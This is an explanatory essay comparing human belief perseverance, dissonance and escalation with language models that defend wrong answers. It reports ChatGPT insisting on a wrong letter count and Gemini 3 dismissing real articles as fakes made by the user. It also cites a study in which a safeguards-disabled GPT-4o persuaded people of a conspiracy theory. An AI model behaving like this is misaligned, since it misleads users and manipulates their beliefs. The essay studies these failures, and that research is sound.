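# Why People and Language Models Defend Earlier Claims: Belief Perseverance, Cognitive Dissonance and Escalation of Commitment

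## What is being compared: people and language models that defend an earlier claim

People often go on defending a claim, a decision or a plan when the facts no longer support it. Social psychologists have studied this since the 1950s, and the best-known mechanisms they have proposed are belief perseverance, cognitive dissonance and escalation of commitment. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes appear to do the same when they repeat a wrong answer, find reasons for it, or continue with a plan that has stopped working. The extent of the similarity matters in practice because a remedy that works on people is more likely to work on a model if both go wrong under the same conditions.

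### A spelling lesson and a fingerprint

In September 2026 a content creator who goes by Husk posted a recording of a conversation with ChatGPT's voice mode. Husk had asked how many e's there are in "seventeen". The chatbot answered three, spelled the word aloud letter by letter, and again answered three. Husk pointed out that there were four. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that after about five rounds of this, the chatbot said "Alright" and fell silent. Husk asked if that meant it agreed. It replied, "No, it's still three." An OpenAI employee later explained that voice mode runs on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model but had not done so here. This is a single conversation that Husk chose to post, so it doesn't show how often such things happen.

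The human case had worse consequences. After the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid on March 11, 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. Eight days after the bombing, the FBI laboratory attributed it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Part of the print looked plainly different from Mayfield's. The examiners attributed the difference to a "double touch", meaning more than one contact with the bag, but had little evidence for this. In mid-April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI examiners said they were "absolutely confident" before they had found out why the Spanish police disagreed. Agents arrested Mayfield on May 6. On May 19 the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian national, and Mayfield was released the next day. These details come from *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006),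 by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

In both cases, someone presented contrary evidence and was given the original claim again with no less confidence. The original claims were of very different quality, though. As many as ten details of the Madrid print corresponded to Mayfield's, a degree of similarity that the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General considered extraordinarily rare. The similarity also misled an outside examiner appointed by the court. The chatbot's claim had no comparable support.

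### The human mechanisms

Belief perseverance is keeping a belief after someone has discredited the evidence that produced it. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave students made-up test scores, then told them the scores were made up. The students still judged their own ability by those scores.

In the theory Leon Festinger published in 1957, cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when they hold inconsistent thoughts or act against their beliefs. They reduce it by changing one of the thoughts, and because an action is hard to undo, they often change their attitude.

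A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has already been spent and can't be recovered. It shouldn't affect what people do next, but it often does.

Escalation of commitment is investing more in a failing course of action, especially one the decision-maker chose. People may do this because they are reluctant to write off sunk costs or because they want to justify their original choice.

Belief perseverance concerns evidence, dissonance concerns consistency, and escalation concerns investment. Hypothetical versions of the Mayfield case can illustrate all three. An examiner who went on seeing Mayfield's finger in the print after learning that the matching details were worthless would show belief perseverance. One who grew surer of the match because they had already reported it under their own name would fit dissonance theory. A bureau that kept up its round-the-clock surveillance because it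 had already spent weeks on it would show escalation of commitment. These would look much alike from the outside. The Inspector General mainly blamed the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence in its own examiners, and did not use these categories.

### How a language model produces a reply

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is often only a piece of a word. To produce a chatbot's reply, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this many times. When researchers refer to a model's "belief", they usually mean little more than the answer it gives the highest probability or the premise its written reasoning relies on.

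The context window is the text available to a model when it writes its next word. In a chat, it holds the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies, each labelled with its conversational role (user or model). A model's earlier answer therefore affects its next one mainly as labelled text. An experimenter can edit that text, but can't edit a person's memory of an earlier answer in the same way. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, replaced a model's first answer with "xx" before asking for a final answer, so the model had no record of what it had chosen.

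Pretraining is learning to predict large amounts of text, most of it written by people. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant, partly by rewarding the replies that human raters prefer. Pretraining data ends at some date, and a model may refuse to believe that the current date is later. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access to Google's Gemini 3, could not at first persuade the model that the year was 2025. Its pretraining data ran only through 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. In Karpathy's own account, in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model dismissed news articles and images as fakes, listed "dead giveaways" that genuine Wikipedia entries were fake, and accused him of making them with generative AI. Karpathy then noticed that the search tool was off. Once it was on,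 the model looked things up and accepted that it was 2025.

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Like a chatbot, an agent can defend a wrong statement, but it can also spend hours of computing time on a wrong approach, which makes it more like the manager with a failing project.

### Doubling down and capitulation

A model doubles down when it repeats, defends or builds on an earlier claim or plan although the evidence it has been given calls for revision. The chatbot that counted three e's repeated its claim, while Gemini defended its own with a list of giveaways. Building on an error is harder to observe because it happens in the reasoning that many models write before they reply, which companies often hide. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined it in models whose full reasoning anyone can read, as they attempted interactive CAPTCHAs,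 the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Each failure came from one wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen, that formed in the first steps. More than four fifths of the reasoning then built on that belief. The models questioned it at least once in 89.4% of the attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%. They tended to invent evidence for it, especially when they had reached a correct alternative or had thought for longer.

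Capitulation is the opposite failure, in which a model drops a correct claim because someone objects. Models are prone to both failures. In *Not One Belief* (2026), challenges with no content made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. Under the grading rules in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), a model holds its position if it gives the correct answer with mild hedging, asks the user for a source, or acknowledges the user's view without agreeing. It capitulates if it drifts towards "you might be right" or presents both sides in a way that leaves the false claim plausible.

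A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on a test of capitulation and very badly on a test of doubling down. Neither score is very informative without a standard for how much the model should have changed its position.

### When holding on is an error

*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) describes the same difficulty with people. To call a belief too resistant, we have to say how much a challenge should change it, and everyday observation rarely lets us do that. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the amount when three inputs are known: the confidence held beforehand, the chance of seeing the new evidence if the claim is true, and the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

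Kumaran and colleagues built their experiment so that all of these were available. They asked, for example, whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 (option A) or 25.3 (option B). The model answers B. It then learns that another model, which is right 70% of the time on such questions, says A, and that it may change its answer. (The other model did not exist. The researchers made up its advice.) Suppose the first model was 75% sure of B. If B is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If A is correct, the adviser is right, which happens 70% of the time. So:

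P(B is correct, given that the adviser says A) = (0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.225 / 0.400 ≈ 56%

The model is right to keep B, which is still the more likely answer, but it should not remain 75% confident. A model that ignored the adviser altogether would also answer B, so measuring confidence can catch errors that counting changed answers misses.

The same sum for other advisers, with the model again 75% sure of B at the start and the adviser again saying A, gives these results:

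| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence in B afterwards | Best final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | B |
| 60% | 67% | B |
| 70% | 56% | B |
| 80% | 43% | A |
| 90% | 25% | A |
| 100% | 0% | A |

If an adviser is right only half the time on a two-way question, its advice should change nothing. The model should switch once the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. New advice also adds to earlier advice. If a second, independent adviser with 70% accuracy also says A, confidence in B falls from 56% to about 36%, so the model should now choose A. If the first adviser merely says A again, nothing changes. Husk saying "it's four" five times should therefore not have counted as five objections. The spelled-out word was decisive, because a correct spelling of a word with three e's cannot contain four.

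Starting confidence matters just as much. If it is 100% instead of 75%, the formula returns 100% unless the adviser is perfect. The FBI examiners were in roughly that position. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General noted that many in their profession claimed absolute certainty and a zero error rate. The Spanish report should have lowered the examiners' confidence, but nobody can say by exactly how much, because nobody had measured how reliable either laboratory was on a print like this one.

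The figure of 56% also assumes that the 75% reflects how often the model is right, and that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's own. Kumaran and colleagues calculated the 75% from the probabilities that the model gave to "a" and "b" as its next word, rescaled to match how often the model was right as closely as possible. They told the model that its adviser had learned from exactly the same dataset, so a careful reasoner might suspect that the two tend to fail on the same questions, and would then treat the 0.3 and the 0.7 as approximations.

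Total discrediting is a simpler case. If fabricated evidence has raised someone's confidence from 50% to 75%, they should return to 50% when they learn of the fabrication. Anderson and colleagues allowed exceptions even to this, because the false evidence may have reminded the person of something true, or of a mechanism that really could be at work. They also thought it reasonable to be suspicious of a challenge to a well-supported theory, since people would be worse off if every stray finding could sway them.

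Gemini was wrong to doubt the year, but its refusal to change its mind may have been reasonable. If it seriously suspected a prankster with an image generator, each article Karpathy supplied was about equally likely to appear whether the year was fake or real, and should have changed its view only a little. It should have expected a date in the following year from the start, because companies release models months after the pretraining data ends and people use them long after that.

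### Same behaviour, same conditions, same cause

The claim that models are like people can mean three things, and the evidence each one needs is different.

The weakest version of the comparison is that models, like people, repeat or defend claims they should revise. The "seventeen" recording and the Mayfield case together support this. The similarity is limited, since a jammed bathroom scale also keeps giving the same reading. Landymore writes that the chatbot "snaps" and "sulks", which attributes a temper to it based on a few short replies.

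A stronger version of the comparison is that the same conditions raise or lower the behaviour in both people and models. Anderson and colleagues found that people held on to a discredited belief more firmly if they had first written an explanation of why it might be true. The matching test is to have a model write such an explanation, withdraw the evidence, and see whether it keeps more of the belief than a model that wrote none. A behaviour that passes tests like this is a functional analogue of the human one, whatever mechanism produces it. In a similar test, Kumaran and colleagues told a model that the earlier answer it could see had come from a different model. Its extra reluctance to change the answer disappeared, which resembles people's preference for options they chose themselves. Whether remedies that work on people should also work on models depends on this version of the claim.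 If imagining the opposite case helps people because it weakens the influence of their own explanation, there is little reason to expect it to help a model that isn't influenced by its own explanations.

The strongest form of the comparison is that the same cause leads people and language models to defend earlier claims. For dissonance, that cause would have to be something like the discomfort Festinger described, and matching behaviour alone can't establish it. A model trained on the writings of stubborn people might be stubborn on the same occasions without sharing the cause, just as a novelist can write a proud character without being proud. Testing for a shared cause requires other methods, such as changing a model's training data to see whether the habit still appears, or tracing how the earlier answer affects processing inside the network. Psychologists have also argued for decades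 over whether discomfort drives people's behaviour in dissonance experiments, so even a complete account of what happens in a model might have no settled human account to match.

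## Belief perseverance: how a belief outlives its evidence

The usual explanation for belief perseverance is that people who receive evidence for a claim think of a reason why it might be true. If they then learn that the evidence was worthless, the claim still seems likely to them because their reason doesn't depend on that evidence. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a scientist who has worked out why early humans might have lived in some region. If the fossils that prompted the idea turn out to be worthless, the scientist still has an argument that people lived there, and will probably still believe it.

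### The explanation stays behind

The 1975 experiments by Ross and colleagues showed the effect before anyone had tested this explanation for it. The two experiments involved 60 female high-school students and 144 female undergraduates. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly a test of social sensitivity and empathy, and were given made-up results. In an ordinary "outcome" debriefing, they then learned that the researchers had fixed their success or failure beforehand, at random. They accepted this, but the false result still strongly influenced even how well they expected to do in future. In the second experiment, observers who watched the test and overheard the debriefing also held on to their impressions of the person they had watched. The observers' own ability wasn't in question, so self-esteem can't be the whole cause.

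Some students received a "process" debriefing, which also described belief perseverance, and this generally removed their false views of their own ability. Debriefings may work less well on feelings. In a dissertation by Miketta, people who appeared to be left out of a virtual ball game by the other players were in a worse mood afterwards. The type of debriefing reputed to be most effective didn't change this, and the effects lasted several hours.

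Anderson and colleagues tested the role of explanations with a question that few students can have cared much about, whether a taste for risk makes someone a better firefighter. In their first experiment, 60 Stanford undergraduates read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and saw how each had chosen between risky and cautious actions on a test. The successful firefighter preferred risk in the version half of the students read, and the unsuccessful one did in the other version. All 60 wrote an explanation of the connection between risk preference and success. The researchers then told 40 of them that the evidence was fictitious, that chance had decided which version each student read, and that the researchers didn't know the true relationship.

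Finally, everyone estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters choose the risky option. Ten other students, who had seen no cases, estimated that successful firefighters choose it 25.5 percentage points more often. Among the debriefed students, those who had read that risk-takers succeed put the difference at 36.0 points, and those who had read the opposite put it at −1.3. Without a debriefing, the figures were 51.8 and −14.2. The debriefing narrowed the gap between the two versions from 66 points to 37. Anderson and colleagues call its impact minimal because the reduction in the students' combined scores was not statistically significant, but a test on groups of 10 and 20 students can easily miss a sizeable reduction.

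The second experiment varied whether its 60 students wrote an explanation. The table shows the gap, calculated from the group averages, between students who had read that risk-takers succeed and students who had read the opposite. A gap of zero would mean that the false evidence no longer had any influence.

| What the students estimated | Not debriefed, no explanation | Debriefed, wrote an explanation | Debriefed, no explanation |
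|---|---|---|---|
| Extra risky choices by successful firefighters (points) | 111 | 74 | 54 |
| The same for five new test questions (points) | 81 | 68 | 36 |
| Success of four new trainees (scale from −4 to 4) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Students who had written an explanation kept 67% to 84% of the original gap, depending on the measure, while the others kept 15% to 48%. A belief can therefore persevere without a written explanation, although some students may have thought of one unprompted. No group wrote an explanation and then skipped the debriefing, so writing may have strengthened the belief at the start instead of protecting it later.

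The kind of explanation also seemed to matter. In the first experiment, students who gave a general reason, such as the need to brave danger to rescue people, held on to their belief more firmly than those who just restated what the two cases had shown. The difference was in the same direction in the second experiment, but it was not statistically significant.

### Is it unreasonable?

The students could all describe the debriefing accurately, and none voiced any suspicion that it was untrue. But they thought the relationship they had happened to read about was the real one. One student worried about the other half of the experiment, since "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative."

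The students may still have had a point, because a fictitious case can draw attention to a real mechanism. Firefighting is dangerous, and a firefighter who never takes risks may save nobody.

The more easily a student could have explained the opposite result, the less the explanation should count. Under Bayes' rule, thinking of a reason for a claim supports it only if reasons are easier to think of for true claims than for false ones. In this experiment, students easily thought of reasons for both results. Those who had read the other version wrote that careful firefighters weigh the dangers while hotheads plunge in. The debriefing told everyone that other students were explaining the opposite result, so they could have asked themselves what they would have written in that case. Later researchers turned this question into a remedy called considering the opposite.

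Anderson and colleagues infer that students made errors by looking at the groups as a whole. The experimenters could push students with equal ease to believe that a taste for risk was more useful to firefighters than they had originally supposed, or less useful. Both can't be true, so the process is unreliable, but this doesn't show which students were wrong.

### New evidence, old beliefs

Outside the laboratory, evidence is seldom completely discredited. More often, people meet new evidence against a belief and judge it more harshly than evidence they like, a tendency called biased assimilation. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 undergraduates, half of them supporters of capital punishment and half opponents. Each read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. One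 study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers had invented both studies and swapped the results for half of the students, so each method supported deterrence for some readers and contradicted it for others. Students on both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted, whichever method it used. Both sides also reported that their views had become more extreme.

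Some suspicion of a contrary study is reasonable, but it is harder to justify moving further apart after reading the same balanced pair of studies. That second result has also held up less well. The students had rated how far their own views had shifted, and Miller and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found that such ratings show polarisation more readily than direct comparisons of attitudes before and after. In three large survey experiments, one of them on capital punishment, Guess and Coppock (2020) found that people on both sides moved towards the evidence they read. They report this in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*

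The strongest claim in this area is that a correction can backfire and strengthen the belief it targets. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Nyhan and Reifler gave 130 students a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some versions added that the official Duelfer Report had found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read this correction were more likely to say that Iraq had had the weapons than those who did not. A second experiment, with 197 students, did not reproduce this result among conservatives in general, but a correction of the claim that tax cuts had raised government revenue did backfire among them.

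Wood and Porter (2019) then looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 politically charged issues, no correction backfired. In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) accepted that backfire is rare. He argued that corrections do make people's beliefs more accurate, but that the improvement fades and politicians and media keep repeating the false claims.

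Recent experiments in which a chatbot argues with people are consistent with this. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that the effect of these conversations did not reliably differ by political party, although the events were highly partisan. After the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, the conversations reduced belief somewhat more among people who had started with a stronger belief in a conspiracy.

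*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) is closer to the debriefing experiments. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards disabled first persuaded people to believe a conspiracy theory, and a debriefing then rebutted the theory point by point. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending lower than it was before the conversation. The firefighter debriefing withdrew the evidence but didn't argue against the conclusion, which may be why so much of the belief remained.

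### Retracting a fact in a model's context

Nobody seems to have repeated the firefighter experiment on a language model. Retraction also works differently for a model than for a person, because in a chat the false statement stays in the context window word for word and the retraction only adds text after it. The model has to determine which statement applies every time it generates a word.

*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) tested whether eight models keep relying on a detail after the user replaces it, using dialogues of the kind a booking assistant handles. The researchers built 214 pairs of dialogues that were the same except for a closing cue, which either left the first detail in force or replaced it. They then hid the first mention from the model. This reduced the model's support for the detail by 14.66 on a logarithmic scale when it was still in force and by 6.31 when the user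 had replaced it, so the old detail had kept a good part of its influence. Four turns after a change, half of the models depended more on the old mention than on the new one.

Logarithms can make changes in very small probabilities look large, so the models' actual choices are more informative. In another set of paired dialogues, a model passed if it chose the valid detail in both versions. Qwen-7B-IT did so in 2.7% of pairs, and the much larger Llama-70B-IT in 72.1%. However, these tests involve a change of plan, in which the old detail was true when the user gave it and nobody had based a theory on it.

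Telling a model to ignore information doesn't reliably help. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini did worse when it was told to forget all the earlier values of an item than when it wasn't. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which models grading answers moved towards an earlier score they could see, even when told to disregard it. The same literature review notes that such models often ignore a wrong reference answer, so the influence of such information varies with its form and the task.

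False claims can also persist in what a model learned in training. In an example from *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeats a scientific claim without accounting for its later correction. This isn't necessarily perseverance, since the model may never have encountered the correction.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests revision more directly. Its conversations use invented words so that models can't rely on facts they already know. A model might be told that things of one kind normally have some property, asked whether a particular one has it, and then told of an exception. The paper compares how often models answered correctly after an update that supported their previous "yes" and after one that defeated it. On this type of problem, GPT-5.1 was right only 3.5% of the time after an update that defeated its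 answer, 94 percentage points less often than after a supporting one. For Gemma-4-12B, the difference was 8 points. The difference was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 comparisons, which covered two types of reasoning.

Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a model that always repeated its previous answer would produce the largest possible difference without judging any evidence. After each update, the researchers also asked the models whether the update had strengthened or weakened the case. GPT-5-mini correctly answered "weakened" for 95.4% of the defeating updates, yet revised its conclusion correctly for only 20.3%. Biased assimilation would have led it to underrate the evidence, so it behaved more like the firefighter students, who accepted the debriefing and kept the belief. But when the question about the evidence came first, Gemma-4-31B's share of correct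 labels fell from 97% to 26%. This weakens the resemblance, because the models apparently understood the evidence less well than their earlier answers suggested.

Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before answering cut its difference from 67 points to 1. GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers but still had a difference of 67 points, so reasoning doesn't reliably remove the difference.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a closer parallel to biased assimilation in models that judge whether an agent has completed its task. Two judges checked the same database migration, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One, which had also seen a false warning from a supposed expert, scored the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other gave it 0.99. The first judge may have been deferring to the expert, whereas the students in 1979 were defending their own opinions.

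Models can be persuaded to change their stated beliefs. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political positions after reading texts from the opposing side. These questions have no agreed answers, so it is hard to say how many of the changes were warranted.

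### Reasoning towards the starting point

Writing out its reasoning might strengthen a model's first impression, much as writing an explanation strengthened the students' beliefs. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this that works even when nobody knows the right answer.

It relies on a property of Bayes' rule. Take the model that was 75% sure of B and is about to hear from an adviser who is right 70% of the time. The adviser will say B with a probability of 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60%, and the model's confidence in B should then rise to 87.5%. The adviser will say A with a probability of 40%, and confidence should then fall to 56.25%. The average of the two outcomes is:

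0.6 × 87.5% + 0.4 × 56.25% = 75%

This is the model's starting confidence, and the same is true of any evidence. Someone who expects the evidence to raise their confidence on average should have raised it already. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. A rational reasoner's belief may move a long way, but the starting belief doesn't predict which way it will move on average.

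He and colleagues therefore fitted a line to many changes of belief:

change in belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀ + error

The Martingale Score is the estimate of the slope β₁, and it should be zero apart from chance. A positive slope means that beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low. With a slope of 0.1, two claims that start at 80% and 20% move 6 points further apart, on average, with each step of reasoning.

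The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model rated how strongly each step of the reasoning supported the claim. When the models reasoned on their own, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for opinions. A prompt that asked for critical thinking barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with it and 0.075 with no prompt. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the slopes differed reliably from zero.

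Forecasts were less accurate in the setups whose slopes were further from zero. At a slope of about 0.04, they were already worse than random guessing. He and colleagues describe this link as causal, but a comparison across setups shows only a correlation. The link did not appear in paper review, and they suggest this is because acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard.

Random errors in rating the starting beliefs would push the slope below zero, so they can't explain the positive results. But initial caution could also explain them. A model that opens at 60% and reaches 80% after working through the question would produce a positive slope, and the increase might be justified. The score detects reasoning that drifts further in the direction it already leaned, as the students of 1979 said their views had done. It can't detect a refusal to move, because a model that never changed its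 belief would score exactly zero, the same as an ideal reasoner. He and colleagues also studied only the models' own reasoning and left responses to new outside evidence for later work.

### How much evidence an answer is worth

Two people can give the same answer, but one may hold it much more firmly than the other. Suppose one has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses and the other has seen 20 heads in 40. Both should put the chance of heads at 50%. After one more head, the first should say 60% and the second about 51%.

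Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the answer the content of a belief and the firmness its weight. They measure weight as the number of new observations the belief is worth. They gave models evidence about a coin, added new tosses, and fitted this equation:

estimate afterwards = c + a × (share of heads in the old evidence) + S × (share of heads in the new evidence)

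With m new tosses, the weight is m × a / S. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight is 64, which correctly matches the number of old tosses.

Nine open-weight models, ranging from 8 to 397 billion parameters, gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses after reading them one by one. After reading a summary of the counts, which contains the same information for this purpose, they gave them the weight of 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. In a separate test on six of the models, the researchers matched the list and the summary so that both led to the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four models the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list, and in a fifth it moved 2.5 times as far after the list as after the summary.

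Li and colleagues propose that these models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and work out how firmly to hold it by rereading the text each time. One sign of this is that the lost weight returned when three of the models reasoned first. They wrote the old and new counts into the context and added them, and 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67, whether summarized or listed. The researchers also planted an answer by altering the activity inside the network, with no supporting text. In the two smallest models, sixteen new tosses removed most of the planted answer, while an irrelevant passage of the same length left it in place. A third model kept the planted answer about as well as an ordinary one. Among the newest commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the summary and the list a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight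 of the list.

If this account is right, a model can keep a belief without its evidence whenever the text includes the conclusion but not the evidence for it. This can easily happen to agents, because programs often compress an agent's earlier work into notes to save space in the context window. Suppose an agent's notes record that a bug is in the parser but omit that the only evidence was one error message. If the message later turns out to be spurious, nothing in the notes connects it to the parser, and the agent may keep looking there.

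## Cognitive dissonance in people and its replication record

The students in the firefighter study held on to a discredited belief even though they had no personal stake in it. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people also have a motive to defend what they have said and done, because they find inconsistency unpleasant.

### Festinger's theory

In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger used "cognitions" to mean pieces of knowledge or opinion about the world, oneself or one's own behaviour. Two related cognitions are dissonant if the opposite of one follows from the other. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues give the example of a man called Paul, who makes dinner-table speeches against animal cruelty while eating steak. His concern for animals conflicts with eating steak, so the theory predicts that he will feel dissonance.

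Paul can get rid of the discomfort in several ways. He could stop eating meat, or decide that animals on "ethical" farms don't really suffer. He could look for reasons to justify eating steak, such as a need for iron, or tell himself that the matter is trivial or that the supermarket is to blame. Psychologists have mostly studied how people change their attitudes to fit what they have already done.

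The theory also covers how strong the dissonance is. If D is the combined weight of everything that conflicts with a cognition and C is the combined weight of everything that supports it, then:

dissonance depends on D / (D + C)

Suppose a student finds a task boring but tells someone it was fun, and this conflict has a weight of 4. If the student's reason for lying has a weight of 1, the ratio is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. If the reason has a weight of 12, the ratio is 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25. These weights are invented. Festinger had no scale for measuring real ones, so the theory predicts the direction of opinion change but not its size. Surprisingly, it predicts that a bribe barely large enough to get someone to lie will change their opinion more than a generous one.

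### One dollar or twenty

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested this on 71 male students at Stanford. Each spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off, and another half hour giving 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then falsely explained that the study was about expectations, that an assistant usually told the next participant how enjoyable the tasks were, and that the assistant had cancelled. He offered some students one dollar, and others twenty dollars (more than $200 today), to stand in and be on call in future. The next participant was really a young woman working for the researchers. When she mentioned that a friend had found the experiment boring, most of the students assured her that it was very interesting. A control group did the tasks but wasn't asked to persuade anyone.

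An interviewer who didn't know what each student had received then asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to 5. The control group's average was −0.45. Students paid twenty dollars averaged almost the same, −0.05, but those paid one dollar averaged 1.35. If the size of the payment made no difference, a gap this large between the two paid groups would occur about 3% of the time.

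These averages leave out 11 students who had become suspicious, turned down the job, told the young woman the truth or asked for her number so that they could explain later. They were seven of the 27 students offered one dollar and four of the 24 offered twenty. The students most certain that the tasks were dull may have been the most likely to turn down the job or tell the truth, and leaving them out would raise the average of the rest.

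Later researchers found the effect of payment hard to interpret and began to vary freedom of choice instead. This became the standard form of induced compliance, in which researchers lead people to argue against their own view and then measure their attitude. All participants write an essay they disagree with, but half are told they are free to refuse and the rest are simply told to write. Those with no choice can blame the experimenter, so they should feel little dissonance. Buttlar and colleagues describe how Jack Brehm, Arthur Cohen and Joel Cooper came to treat choice as necessary for the effect.

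### Rival explanations

Daryl Bem argued in *Self-Perception* (1967) that people work out their own attitudes much as an onlooker would, by noticing what they do and why. An onlooker would conclude that someone who praises a task for one dollar probably likes it, but that someone paid twenty may just want the money. Bem described the 1959 experiment to outside observers, and their guesses about the students' attitudes followed the same pattern as the students' own ratings. This explanation doesn't require discomfort. It also predicts that choice matters, because an essay written under orders reveals little about its writer.

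Since both theories predicted the same ratings, researchers tried to test the discomfort directly. In *Dissonance and the Pill* (1974), Zanna and Cooper gave students a harmless pill before they wrote the essay. Students who expected the pill to make them tense did not shift towards the view they had argued for, presumably because they blamed the pill for their unease. Bem's theory involves no such unease. But the experiment had only ten people in each group. In *Dissonance and Self-Perception* (1977), Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed that Bem's process operates when people argue for something close to their own view, and dissonance when they argue for something they reject.

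Elliot Aronson's self-consistency theory traces the discomfort of dissonance to a narrower source, a conflict between what people do and their idea of themselves as honest and sensible. A student who thinks "I am a decent person" should be more disturbed by lying to a stranger than a student who expects to lie now and then. Claude Steele's self-affirmation theory predicts the reverse, since people who think well of themselves can reassure themselves by thinking of their other virtues. Self-consistency theory also predicts that people can feel dissonance after saying something they fully believe, when they recall failing to act on it. Stone, Aronson and colleagues tested this in *Inducing Hypocrisy as a Means of Encouraging Young Adults to Use Condoms* (1994). Students who recorded a talk in favour of condoms and then recalled times they had not used them were the most likely to buy some afterwards.

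The simplest alternative to dissonance is self-persuasion, in which people who think up arguments for a position find some of them convincing. On this account, neither discomfort nor free choice should matter. Festinger and Carlsmith considered this explanation and had two people rate recordings of what the students told the young woman. If anything, the students paid twenty dollars had argued slightly better, so extra effort couldn't explain why those paid one dollar changed their minds more.

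### Thirty-nine laboratories

By the 2010s psychologists had learned that many famous results disappear in larger experiments, and Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, put this one to the test. They started from a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, in which 30 students wrote about banning alcohol on campus. Its effect was enormous, with a Cohen's d of 2.40. (Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. In social psychology, 0.3 or 0.4 is typical.)

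The replication involved 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At nearly all of the laboratories, the topic was an increase in tuition fees. An experimenter asked one group to write arguments for the increase and reminded them that they could refuse. They agreed aloud and received a form confirming that the choice was theirs before they wrote. The experimenter told a second group to write arguments for the increase. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the university to look into. After exclusions, mostly of students who had guessed the study's purpose or were leaving the university, 3,822 remained for the main comparison. The table gives group averages.

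| | For the increase, free to refuse | For the increase, told to write | Neutral topic, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the increase afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

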